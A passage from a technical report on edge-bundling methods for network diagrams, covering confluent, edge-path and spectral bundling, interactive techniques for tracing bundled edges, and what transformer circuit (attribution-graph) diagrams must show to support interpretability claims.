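Without the edge from C to Z, A and B still connect to all three targets, but C connects only to X and Y. The power graph now needs a box for A and B, a box for X, Y and Z, and a smaller box inside the second for X and Y. One edge joins the first two boxes, and another joins C to the smallest box. In the confluent version, the trunk from A and B reaches a junction where a strand branches off to Z. The trunk then continues to a second junction, where C's line joins it before it forks to X and Y. C's line has to join at an angle that would make a path from C to Z turn sharply.

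That drawing has eight pieces for eight edges, so one missing edge removes the whole saving in lines. If A–X and B–Y are also missing, each source lacks a different target. The remaining six edges form a ring, and no two sources share more than one target, so there is nothing useful to merge. A force-directed program could still draw all six as one trunk.

Bach and colleagues saw the same breakdown in larger networks. When every node has an edge to every other in both directions, their drawing consists of two neat bundles, one for each direction. When they removed 1%, 2% and then 5% of the edges, the two bundles quickly turned into many overlapping ones. They found that confluent drawings work best for sparse networks and for those with many complete groups, such as authors and their papers, and that dense but incomplete networks come out cluttered.

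Confluent drawing also normally has to set the positions of the nodes. In *Edge-Path Bundling*, Wallinger and colleagues adapted it to keep the airports of the US airline graph in place. The edges became 29% longer on average. In the paper's table, the ambiguity score was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for straight lines (the text gives 0.59). Confluent drawing doesn't stop long curves from crossing at shallow angles, which the score also counts.

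### Groups that are not in the data

A confluent drawing can show every connection correctly and still suggest a false structure. The clearest case is a clique, a set of nodes in which every node is connected to every other. All the nodes in a clique are connected in the same way, but the method has to divide the clique into groups before it can bundle the edges.

A clique of four nodes, A, B, C and D, has six edges. The program can put A and B in one group and C and D in another, merge the four edges between the groups, and draw A–B and C–D separately. It could just as well have paired A with C or A with D. Each choice produces two pairs joined by a trunk, and a reader could easily conclude that the members of a pair belong together. A clique of eight nodes can be grouped into pairs, and then pairs of pairs, in 315 equally good ways.

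In larger cliques, Bach and colleagues found branching patterns that looked like a tree with major backbones, although the data had no such structure. A reader can still trace each connection but may misread the groups. Loosening the bundles may help, and the researchers left open whether training could fully solve the problem. Power graphs have a similar weakness because some people assume the nodes in a box are connected to each other, when the box means only that they have the same neighbours.

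### Bundling an edge along an existing path

Edge-path bundling takes a finished straight-line drawing, leaves the nodes in place, and reroutes long edges along chains of shorter ones. It has two main settings. The distortion limit, k, sets how long a detour can be, and the exponent, d, sets how strongly the program favours paths made of short edges. The program works as follows:

1. Give each edge a weight equal to its length raised to the power d, and sort the edges from longest to shortest.
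2. Take the next edge, skipping it if it is locked.
3. Find the path between its two ends with the lowest total weight, without using the edge itself or any edge that is already bundled.
4. If there is no such path, or it is more than k times as long as the edge, leave the edge straight.
5. Otherwise, draw the edge as a smooth curve guided by the nodes on the path, and lock the edges of the path so that they stay straight.

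A network of five nodes shows what the settings do. A is at (0, 0), B at (4, 3), C at (8, 0), D at (2, −3) and E at (6, −3). The edges are A–C, A–B, B–C, A–D, D–E and E–C. The program starts with A–C because it is the longest edge, and could reroute it along either A–B–C or A–D–E–C.

| Route from A to C | Length | Weight if d = 1 | Weight if d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edge | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Through B | 10 | 10 | 50 |
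| Through D and E | 11.2 | 11.2 | 42 |

With d = 1, the program bends A–C towards B, because that is the shorter detour. With d = 2, it bends the edge towards D and E, because squaring the lengths gives two edges of length 5 a larger total than three shorter ones. If k = 2, the path can be up to 16 units long, so both routes are acceptable. The other edges stay straight in either case. For example, the only other route from A to B is 16.2 units long, and the limit for that edge is 10.

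The two settings can also work against each other. With d = 2 and k = 1.3, the limit is 10.4 units. The program chooses the route through D and E, rejects it as too long, and leaves A–C straight, although the route through B would have been short enough.

Wallinger and colleagues used k = 2 and d = 2 in their experiments. They found that values of k below 1.5 produced very little bundling. In a directed network, an edge can only follow a path that leads in the same direction.

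Two edges in unconnected parts of a network cannot merge under this rule, because no path joins them. Edge-path bundling therefore leaves the straight-line drawing unchanged for the random graph of 500 separate edges, where KDEEB did badly.

### Fewer false routes, but not fewer false direct links

The method is much less successful at showing which nodes are directly connected. Suppose the program draws two direct flights, Portland–Miami and Seattle–Tampa, along the same route through Denver and Atlanta. A reader might think there is a direct flight from Portland to Tampa when there may be none, although a passenger could make the trip by changing planes in Denver and Atlanta.

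The scores for the US migration graph show the difference. The last three columns give the ambiguity score when only direct edges count as true connections, then when paths of up to two edges count, and then when paths of up to three edges count.

| Drawing | Ink | Direct edge only | Up to 2 edges | Up to 3 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Force-directed | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
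| KDEEB | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Edge-path | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Edge-path bundling removes almost as much ink as KDEEB. If paths of two or three edges count as connections, it is slightly less ambiguous than the straight lines. If only direct edges count, it does no better than force-directed bundling, and 89% of the connections it implies are false. The method therefore helps a lot with checking whether one place can be reached from another in a few steps, but little or not at all with checking for a direct link.

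Edges and bundles can still cross at shallow angles, and some curves take convoluted routes. In directed networks, edges going in opposite directions can follow the same path and become impossible to tell apart. *Edge-Path Bundling* evaluates its method with computed measures and example pictures but does not test it with readers.

### A direct edge that looks like a detour

Edge-path bundling can also hide an existing edge. In the five-node network with d = 1, the program draws A–C along the path from A to B to C. If the bundling is strong enough to merge the lines completely, a reader can see that A and C are connected through B, but not whether they also have a direct edge.

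This is still less ambiguous than a line that happens to pass under a node, which five different networks could produce, as counted earlier. Edge-path bundling bends edges only along existing ones, so a reader who knows the method can be sure that A–B and B–C are real. That leaves two possible networks, one with A–C and one without.

The longer the chain, the more networks fit the picture. A chain of four nodes has three possible shortcuts, each of which may or may not exist, so eight networks fit. A chain of five nodes has six possible shortcuts, so 64 networks fit.

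The curve for A–C often misses B by a gap that, in a small drawing, could help a reader recognize it as a separate edge. With only A, B and C as guide points, the curve passes 1.5 units below B, halfway between B and the straight line. Wallinger and colleagues added a guide point in the middle of each step, which narrows the gap to about 1.1 units. When dozens of edges follow the same path, other curves may fill the gap. A thicker line between A and B would show that another edge runs along it, but not where that edge ends.

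The usual ambiguity score doesn't detect this problem. A, B and C all have edges to each other, so the picture implies no false connections and these three edges add nothing to the score. But a reader could miss a real connection.

On the airline graph, *Edge-Path Bundling* shows two streams of flights running east from the west coast, with Denver apparently acting as a guide point. The picture correctly shows that passengers can travel east via Denver, but a nonstop flight whose line bends towards Denver can look like a trip with a change of planes there.

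### Making edge-path bundling faster

The original program took 7.5 hours to bundle a graph of 269,000 links between Amazon products, and spent most of that time searching for paths among all the edges. *Faster Edge-Path Bundling through Graph Spanners* (Wallinger, Archambault and colleagues, 2023) reduced the work by first choosing a smaller set of edges, called a spanner, to serve as paths.

To build the spanner, the program goes through the edges from shortest to longest. It skips an edge if the edges kept so far connect its two nodes by a path at most t times as long as the edge, and keeps it otherwise. It then bundles the skipped edges along paths in the spanner. In the five-node network with t = 2, the program skips only A–C, because a path of length 10 already connects A and C when it reaches that edge.

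The program can also split the network into parts that share at most one node and process each part separately, because an edge and its alternative path always form a loop, and a loop cannot span two such parts.

With both changes, the new version was between 5 and 256 times faster than the original, depending on the graph. On the Amazon graph, a faster rewrite of the original program took 47 minutes, while the new version took 11 seconds. The drawings were about equally good by the usual measures. On the airline graph, for example, the ambiguity score went from 0.79 to 0.80 and ink from 0.57 to 0.58. The spanner makes the method practical for much larger networks, but it does not help a reader distinguish a direct edge from a path.

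### Planning the layout around the bundles

Edge-path bundling works better if the layout provides short, fairly straight paths. In *Bundling-Aware Graph Drawing* (2024), Archambault, Liotta and colleagues therefore choose the paths before placing the nodes. Their program first selects a skeleton of edges that lie on many of the shortest paths in the network. It then arranges the nodes so that their distances on the page match their distances along the skeleton as closely as possible. Finally, it adds the remaining edges and bundles them along the skeleton where the detour is short enough.

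They tested two new versions on 100 artificial networks of 20 to 200 nodes, designed to resemble social networks. The baseline laid out the whole network first and then applied the spanner version of edge-path bundling. The table also includes confluent drawings, which they compared with the new versions at a single setting.

| Comparison | Method | Distortion | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | Layout first, then bundling | 1.39 | 0.70 |
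| All settings | Bundling-aware drawing | 1.13–1.14 | 0.63–0.64 |
| One setting (t = 6) | Confluent drawing | 1.75 | 0.65 |
| One setting (t = 6) | Bundling-aware drawing | 1.16–1.17 | 0.66–0.67 |

The average detour fell from 39% to about 14%, but the change in ambiguity was small by comparison. In a random pair of drawings, one from the baseline and one from the new method, the baseline drawing would be more ambiguous only about 57% of the time. In an example with 156 nodes and 815 edges, the detour fell from 52% to 18%, but ambiguity fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. Confluent drawings remained slightly less ambiguous, despite their much longer edges.

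The method can't be used on a map because it has to choose where the nodes go. Archambault and colleagues also leave open whether better scores make a drawing easier to read. In *Bundling-Aware Graph Drawing Revisited*, Wallinger, Piselli and colleagues (2025) tried several other ways to carry out the same three steps. According to the abstract, these again outperformed earlier approaches on computed measures of bundling and layout.

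### Comparing edges by their role in the network

*Fast and Faithful Edge Bundling using Spectral Sparsification*, from April 2026, returns to force-directed bundling and adds a measure of each edge's role in the network. This measure, effective resistance, is the electrical resistance between an edge's two ends when every edge in the network is a one-unit resistor. An edge that is the only link between two parts of the network has an effective resistance of 1. Other routes between its ends lower the value because they also carry current. In the five-node network, A–C has an effective resistance of 0.55, since current can also flow through B or through D and E.

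SEB2, the version with the best results, multiplies the usual compatibility score of two edges by the ratio of their lower resistance to their higher one. Edges with resistances of 0.8 and 0.9 keep 89% of their score, while edges with 0.1 and 0.2 keep only half. The other version, SEB1, multiplies the score by 1 minus the difference between the resistances, so both pairs would keep 90%.

On 11 graphs, SEB2 reduced detours by an average of 46% and ambiguity by 17% compared with edge-path bundling. It also bundled less. Its edges covered 87% as many pixels as straight lines did, while those drawn by edge-path bundling covered 71%. The largest reductions in ambiguity came on three graphs with very dense clusters inside a sparse structure. On the air traffic and migration graphs, edge-path bundling was slightly less ambiguous.

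Ordinary force-directed bundling is a more informative baseline because SEB2 adds only one factor to it. The average ambiguity score was 0.591 for edge-path bundling, 0.559 for force-directed bundling and 0.545 for SEB2. Force-directed bundling alone therefore achieved most of SEB2's improvement over edge-path bundling. Some of the rest may reflect weaker bundling, since force-directed bundling covered 81% as many pixels as the straight lines.

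SEB2 doesn't rule out false connections either, because two unrelated edges can play the same role in a network. In the original four-node example, A–C and B–D are each the only link between their ends, so both have a resistance of 1. Dividing one resistance by the other gives 1, which leaves their compatibility score unchanged, and the program merges them as before.

The paper also describes a way to cut the running time of several bundling methods by an average of 61%. The program first removes many of the edges, choosing which to keep according to their resistance, and bundles only those that remain. The overall shape stays similar, but the particular edge a reader is looking for may no longer be in the drawing.

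Like the papers on edge-path bundling and bundling-aware drawing, this one relies on computed measures and visual comparisons by the researchers. The scores also vary between papers. For edge-path bundling on the migration graph, the ambiguity score counting only direct edges was 0.89 in 2021, 0.68 in 2023 and 0.75 in 2026. These differences are larger than most of the improvements the papers report, so the scores are useful only for comparing methods within the same paper.

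## Can interaction recover an edge hidden in a bundle?

A program that draws a bundled diagram still has the full list of edges, even where their lines have merged on the screen. A reader who can't tell which nodes a line connects can find out by loosening the bundle, pointing at a node or moving a lens over the merged lines. Readers can use these techniques to answer almost any question about a single edge, but only if they think to ask it.

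### Loosening the bundles

The simplest control is a slider for bundling strength. In the software example, each time the reader lowers β by 0.1, the calls from billing to logging and from invoices to dates move 0.3 units farther apart in the middle, making it easier to see which ends belong together.

However, the slider loosens every bundle at once, so the rest of the drawing may be cluttered again by the time two edges are far enough apart to follow. It also cannot move edges further apart than they were as straight lines, so a very dense network is unreadable whether its edges are bundled or straight.

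### Highlighting the edges of one node

Highlighting changes the colour of lines without moving them. In the program Moscovich, Chevalier and colleagues (2009) built for *Topology-Aware Navigation in Large Networks*, clicking a node turns its edges red and fades everything else to light grey. In the program Telea and Ersoy (2010) present in *Image-Based Edge Bundles*, the user only has to move the mouse over a node to highlight edges.

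Suppose a trunk holds the edges A–C and B–D. When the reader points at A, the strand to C lights up and the strand to D stays grey, showing that A is connected to C and not to D. If A had several edges, they might still overlap, but every branch would lead to one of A's neighbours because all the edges start at A. A merged trunk with three nodes on each side could represent any of 265 networks, and pointing at each of the three nodes on the left in turn shows which one it is. A highlighted line can still pass under a node it doesn't join, so the program should highlight the neighbouring nodes as well.

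Some programs show more than one step at a time. *Supporting visual queries on medium sized node-link diagrams* describes one in which part of the network sways when the user selects a node. The program chooses that part with a breadth-first search, which collects the node's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. The technique is meant for diagrams of up to a few thousand nodes.

In a bundled drawing, connections two steps from a selected node can still be ambiguous. Suppose A connects to B and C, B connects to X, and C connects to Y. Selecting A makes all four edges move or light up together. If B–X and C–Y share a trunk, the reader has to select B separately to find out whether it connects to X or Y.

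### Pushing edges aside

*EdgeLens* (Wong, Carpendale and Greenberg, 2003) deals with edges that pass under nodes they don't join. Its lens follows the mouse and bends nearby edges away from the lens's centre, while the nodes stay still. This moves passing edges to one side of a node but leaves edges that end there attached.

For each edge, the program finds the point closest to the centre of the lens. If that point is within the lens's radius, the program pushes it outwards and redraws the edge as a smooth curve between the same two nodes. In a simple version of the formula, a point at distance d from the centre of a lens with radius R moves to a distance of

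2d / (1 + d/R).

A point halfway to the rim moves to two-thirds of the way, and a point on the rim stays put.

This does little for a tight bundle. If two parallel edges lie 1 and 2 units from the centre of a lens with a radius of 10, their closest points move to about 1.8 and 3.3 units, so the gap grows only from 1 to 1.5. This formula can at most double a gap, and it cannot separate points that coincide. The user can get around this by first selecting a node, which turns its edges red and keeps them in place while the lens pushes the others away.

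Wong and colleagues tested two versions of the lens on 16 people with a background in computer science. Spline bent each edge along its whole length, while Bubble bent only the part inside the lens. On a map of Canadian airline routes, participants looked for the route with the fewest stops between two cities, completing four tasks with each lens. With Spline they found significantly more of the best routes and gave fewer wrong answers, and all 16 preferred it. Completion times did not differ significantly. Nobody did the tasks without a lens, and the routes were drawn as straight lines, so the experiment did not measure how much either lens would help with a bundle.

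Edge Plucking, which Wong and Carpendale (2005) introduced in *Supporting Interactive Graph Exploration with Edge Plucking*, lets the user drag edges out of the way. *Multi-touch Graph Interaction*, by Schmidt, Nacenta and colleagues, includes a touch-screen version among five techniques that users can combine. Hurter, Ersoy and Telea (2011) note in *Generalizing Semantic Lenses for Large Element-based Plots* that plucking gives the user more control than a lens but takes more work. They also point out that overlapping edges are hard to select. This is a particular problem in a bundle, where the edge a reader wants may be underneath many others.

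### Unbundling only some of the edges

Hurter and colleagues' own program, MoleView, can take selected edges out of a bundle and leave the rest. It stores a bundled and an unbundled version of the same drawing. The user places a lens over part of the bundled version and picks a range of values with the mouse wheel. Points on the matching edges then glide to

λ · (bundled position) + (1 − λ) · (unbundled position),

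with λ falling from 1 to 0. When the user releases the mouse button, the points glide back.

One MoleView example is a map of 17,275 flights over France, coloured by altitude. Choosing a range of altitudes loosens only the stretches of flight path in that range. Similarly, if a bundle of 200 software dependencies contained five of a rare type, MoleView could separate just those five, whereas a slider would loosen all 200.

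The lens can affect just the part of each edge beneath it, whole edges, or whole bundles. Whole edges are better for tracing, because if the program loosens only the part under the lens, the lines separate inside it and merge again at the rim. A reader can then count the lines but may not be able to tell where they go. Hurter and colleagues demonstrate this with example pictures and don't report a test with readers.

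Telea and Ersoy address a related problem, where bundles cover other bundles. Their program draws each bundle as a solid shape, and a "digging lens" thins the shapes near the mouse. In one example, the lens reveals eight bundles at one spot. Moving the mouse over the red one brings it to the front and shows that it links three groups of nodes, all within a few seconds. The lens fails where long bundles of equal thickness lie almost exactly on top of each other, because it shrinks them equally and the lower one stays hidden.

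Twenty computer science students each used this tool for five to eight hours over a week to find dependencies between parts of a large program. Telea and Ersoy switched off searching, filtering and node selection so the students would concentrate on the edges. All 18 students who finished said the lens untangled a chosen spot effectively but left overlaps elsewhere. No group worked without the lens for comparison, and the researchers report the students' opinions instead of error rates.

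### Sliding along an edge

Moscovich and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on networks too large to read on one screen. One of their techniques, Link Sliding, lets the user drag the cursor along an edge like a bead on a wire. The view moves with the cursor, and on long edges it zooms out towards the middle and back in at the end.

The program bundles a node's edges only when the user starts sliding from it, merging those that leave in similar directions until three to five lines remain. At each fork, the user steers onto one of the branches. Since all the edges in these bundles share the starting node, every branch leads to a real neighbour of that node.

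The other technique, Bring & Go, removes the need to follow a line. When the user selects a node, copies of all its neighbours move in close around it, each keeping its original direction from the node. Selecting a copy takes the user to the real node. On a map of about 700 flights, someone looking for a route from Sydney to Tel Aviv could bring in Sydney's neighbours, select London, and find Tel Aviv among London's neighbours.

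Twelve people tried both techniques and two ordinary ones: panning and zooming with the mouse, and moving around with a small overview map. Both ordinary techniques included the red highlighting described above. The two networks had 1,000 nodes each, one with 1,485 edges and the other with 2,488. Participants counted a node's neighbours that had animal names, followed a marked edge to its end, then returned to a neighbour they had seen earlier.

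| Technique | Counting neighbours | Wrong counts, denser network | Following an edge | Returning to a node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and zoom | 27.2 s | 25% | 7.0 s | 15.6 s |
| Overview map | 21.0 s | 42% | 5.6 s | 13.3 s |
| Link Sliding | 24.0 s | 33% | 4.9 s | 12.0 s |
| Bring & Go | 8.5 s | 10% | 4.2 s | 7.2 s |

Highlighting wasn't enough when the neighbours were scattered over a large drawing. Even with the edges in red and everything else in grey, people miscounted in a quarter or more of the trials on the denser network. Some of those errors must come from having to move around to read the labels, which would matter less in a diagram that fits on the screen. Bring & Go did best by collecting the labels in one place. A plain list of neighbours might have done as well, but nobody tested one.

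Bundling may also have made sliding harder. Following one edge with Link Sliding took 3.8 seconds on the sparser network and 6 seconds on the denser one, while the other techniques took about the same time on both. Moscovich and colleagues suggest that bundles change the direction in which an edge leaves its node and add forks that aren't nodes in the network. Going back is awkward too, because the program draws a new set of bundles from the other end. They didn't test Link Sliding without bundles, so this explanation is their best guess.

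Both techniques take the user to a node without showing much of its surroundings, which can matter when deciding where to go next. Ghani, Henry Riche and Elmqvist (2011) make this criticism in *Dynamic Insets for Context-Aware Graph Navigation*.

### The case for overview first, lookup second

If a reader can look up any edge, the bundled drawing only has to help the reader decide where to look. Lhuillier and colleagues describe bundling as global and automatic, and interactive decluttering as local and on demand, so the two could work well together. A developer could decide from the thick bundle between Finance and Utilities that these packages deserve attention, then point at the billing module to see exactly what it calls.

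Telea and Ersoy make a similar argument for their simplified bundles. They think people mostly examine individual edges after choosing a few nodes of interest, and that highlighting then works equally well whether the overview is detailed or coarse.

Highlighting is a good answer to the objection that bundling destroys information. Nguyen and Eades' measure of faithfulness applies to a single fixed picture, and a merged trunk scores poorly on it. But a display with highlighting can produce a different picture for each node, and a reader could reconstruct the whole network from those pictures together. For a reader who already has a question about two particular nodes, a bundled diagram with highlighting is probably better than a cluttered straight-line diagram without it.

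### Connections that nobody checks

Interaction is limited because readers check only the connections they doubt. Someone who sees a smooth curve from A to D and believes the two are connected has no reason to point at A. Participants in Wallinger, Akbulut and colleagues' study noticed that the drawings were ambiguous, but even they would not have known which connections to check.

Overlooked edges are even less likely to prompt a check. A developer who thinks he sees a call from billing to dates may look it up before relying on it and find that it doesn't exist. If he misses the direct call from billing to logging, he has no reason to look for it. Interaction therefore probably corrects more false connections than missed ones. A program could help by marking where readers are likely to go wrong, as the heatmap in AmbiguityVis does, so that they know where to point.

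Checking every node interactively takes too long. Counting a node's neighbours with Bring & Go took 8.5 seconds on average. At that rate, going through the 235 airports of the US airline graph would take 33 minutes. The actual time would be longer, because those airports have about 18 neighbours each and the nodes in the experiment had five or ten.

Longer paths take more time to find. If every node leads to ten others, finding all the three-step routes from one node means looking up that node, its ten neighbours and their hundred neighbours, or 111 nodes in all. At the same speed, that takes about 16 minutes. A program can search for routes between two named nodes much faster, but then the reader hardly needs the drawing.

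Readers cannot interactively check an edge in a printed figure or in a screenshot in a paper or slide. Whoever makes the figure can highlight one node's edges before saving it, which answers their own question. A reader with a question about a different node must still try to follow its edges through the bundle.

### How little of this has been tested

The main experiments on bundling used static images, so they may understate how well people could trace bundled edges in a good interactive program.

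The studies by Telea, Hoogendorp and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues did allow interaction, but with both bundled and unbundled diagrams. To find out how much highlighting makes up for bundling, researchers would have to test bundled and unbundled drawings of the same network, each with and without highlighting.

Experimenters would also have to choose their questions carefully. In Moscovich and colleagues' test, the edge to follow was already marked in orange. Asking "Is A connected to D?" gives similar help, because it tells people which node to point at. In a harder and more realistic test, participants would explain how part of a network is connected, and experimenters would record which mistaken beliefs the participants stopped to check.

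## What does a claim about a transformer circuit require a diagram to show?

A claim about how a language model reached an answer can depend on four things in a circuit diagram: which node influences which, whether the influence is direct or passes through other nodes, whether it raises or lowers its target, and how large it is. Two papers from Anthropic introduced a kind of diagram that several other labs have since reproduced. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to make it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024.

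### Finding nodes inside a model

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In its layers, attention moves information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token using simple units called neurons. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) define a circuit as a minimal part of the model's computation graph that performs a specific task.

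A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor nodes for a circuit graph. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLPs using "features", many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Training penalizes the transcoder for having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

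In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the substitute, which has features in place of MLPs, chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To make the output match exactly on a single prompt, the researchers copy the original model's attention patterns and add back whatever the features got wrong as "error nodes". But error nodes have no inputs and no interpretation, so a reader tracing a path backwards has to stop at the first one they reach.

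An attribution graph has four kinds of node: active features, error nodes, prompt tokens, and possible outputs. Each feature node stands for one feature at one token. If a Texas feature is active on two tokens, it appears as two nodes, which can have different edges. Haklay and colleagues criticize earlier methods of finding circuits for ignoring such differences between positions.

### Calculating the edges

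The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t),

where a(s) is how strongly the source feature is active and w(s → t) is the weight of the connection. With attention held fixed, everything between two features is linear, so the program can calculate all the edges into one target in a single backward pass through the model. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total is above a threshold.

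Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 2 to a "say Austin" feature, which promotes the word "Austin" as the next token. The edge between them is then 3 × 2 = +6. If a "say a capital" feature adds 3 and a "Dallas" feature adds 1, the total input is 10. A negative weight would give a negative edge and lower the total. These numbers are invented, but a real graph works the same way with many more inputs.

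All these values apply to one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces in a joint review by several labs, published on the interpretability website Neuronpedia. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

### Pruning the graph

A ten-token prompt with 235 active features per token produces 2,350 feature nodes, which form about 2.8 million pairs. Influence only runs forwards through the layers, so not every pair can have an edge, but Ameisen and colleagues say that the graphs for even short prompts can have millions of edges. They therefore prune each graph, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output.

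The program first ignores the signs of the edges and divides each edge by the total going into its target, so that the inputs to every node add up to 1. In the example, "say Austin" gets 0.6 of its input from "Texas", 0.3 from "say a capital" and 0.1 from "Dallas". The strength of a longer path is the product of its steps. If "Dallas" also supplies 0.8 of the input to "Texas", the path through "Texas" has a strength of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Adding the direct edge gives "Dallas" a total influence on "say Austin" of 0.58. For a whole graph, the program adds up paths of every length with

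B = A + A² + A³ + …,

where A is now the table of one-step shares, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on.

By default, the program keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Most of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes. If edges were spread evenly, removing 90% of the nodes would remove 99% of the edges, and cutting weak edges would then reduce the remainder by a factor of five.

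A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. By the Crossing Lemma from the start of this report, any drawing of 300 nodes and 20,000 edges has at least 3.2 million crossings. Stricter pruning makes the graph smaller but leaves more of the computation unexplained. The next table gives Ameisen and colleagues' figures for one prompt, in which the 18-layer model completes an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

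| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The program ignores signs when it ranks nodes and edges, so pruning keeps strong negative edges. But the influence score doesn't show whether a node's influence is positive or negative. If the direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" were −1 instead of +1, the score for "Dallas" would still be 0.58, even though its direct influence would oppose its influence through "Texas".

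Pruning is a bigger problem for claims that something is absent. To say that Dallas affects the answer *only* through Texas, a researcher has to rule out a direct edge from Dallas to the answer. An edge missing from the pruned graph might have fallen below the cut-off, so the researcher would have to check the full graph.

### Grouping features into supernodes

Several features in a graph often have the same role. In one acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but all that matters is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues group such features by hand into a "supernode", drawn as one box. They generally want the features in a group to affect later nodes in the same direction. If one feature raised a target by 2 and another lowered it by 2, adding the effects would make the group appear to have none.

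Grouping therefore takes judgement and time. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that produced all the groups they needed. Later work has made progress. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tests an automated approach on prompts about state capitals. It finds that features in early layers often carry over when one city replaces another, while features that promote a particular answer sit in later layers and are more specialized. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) reports a method that uses language models to build the groups. The method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts that required a two-step inference about capitals.

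That result is encouraging for anyone who wants readable diagrams of many prompts, but finding the right box is easier than establishing what the arrows into and out of it mean.

### What the viewers draw and hide

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs, with a viewer on Neuronpedia. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the viewer's four panes:

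- The first shows the whole pruned graph, with a control for pruning it further.
- The second lists the nodes that most affect the selected node, and those it most affects.
- The third shows examples of text that activate the selected feature, and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses most.
- The fourth shows a smaller graph of the nodes the user has pinned, with weighted edges, where the user can also group nodes and label them.

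A researcher usually starts from the output, selects a node, looks at its strongest inputs and works backwards. Like the highlighting described in the previous section, this gives reliable answers about one node at a time. Someone who sees only the finished diagram relies on the researcher's choice of which nodes to pin.

Neither Ameisen and colleagues nor Hanna and colleagues mention edge bundling when describing the viewer. They deal with clutter by pruning, selecting and grouping. The layout also helps with direction. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, every edge points upwards because a node's height depends on the longest path to it from the prompt.

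Some influences are missing from the graph itself, so no drawing of it can show them. The most important are those that determine which words the model attends to. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. By default, the graph also leaves out inactive features, even if their suppression by another feature determined the answer.

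Newer tools fill some of these gaps. Neuronpedia now links to a circuit tracer from the research group OpenMOSS that includes features for attention. These features will probably make graphs more complete, but the extra kinds of nodes and edges also give readers more to follow.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin" with a probability of 98%. It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or through a memorized link between the two cities. Their graph contains both routes. In the first, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin", partly through a group of "say Austin" features. The second is a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

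Different claims about this example need different information from the diagram:

| Claim | What a reader has to be able to see |
|---|---|
| "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features | Both ends of the edge |
| Dallas affects the answer through Texas and also by a shortcut | The direct edge, separate from the two-step route |
| One feature makes "Austin" less likely | The sign of the edge |
| The two-step route matters more than the shortcut | The size of the influence along each route |

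A diagram needs only a node to support the simplest claim, that "Texas" features were active. To support the first claim in the table, it also has to show where each edge begins and ends. The words "capital" and "Dallas" both contribute to the answer, but only "Dallas" has much influence on "Texas". A reader who mixed up the two sources would get the mechanism wrong even though every box was correct.

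The difference between direct and mediated effects is central here because the researchers were asking whether the model reasons in two steps. Without the shortcut in the diagram, the answer would seem to depend entirely on the Texas step, while without the two-step route, the model would seem to have memorized the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that a source often influences a target by several routes of different lengths, so this distinction is likely to matter in many other graphs.

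"Direct" also means only that the influence doesn't pass through another feature in the graph, and it may still pass through attention at several layers. The length of a path also depends on the type of transcoder. In one comparison, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer version contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. A claim about the number of steps therefore describes the replacement model as well as the original.

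A diagram needs to show whether each edge makes its target more or less likely, because this sign can reverse the explanation. Alongside the "say Austin" features, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that is active when "Austin" is the likely next word but makes the model less likely to choose it. They suspect that such features keep the model from becoming overconfident. A line with no sign between this feature and "Austin" would look like support for the answer.

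To support a claim about which of two routes contributes more to a result, a diagram has to show the size of each contribution. The arrows in Lindsey and colleagues' simplified diagram mark strong connections but carry no numbers, so they show that the two-step route and the shortcut both exist but not how much each contributes. This is enough to support their main claim, that two-step reasoning takes place alongside a shortcut, but would not be enough to support a claim that Haiku mostly reasons in two steps.

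### Testing a path

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to check claims based on it in the original model. They change the activity of some features and observe the effect on other features and on the answer. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups and labels before running these tests, which reduces the risk of adjusting the groups to fit the results.

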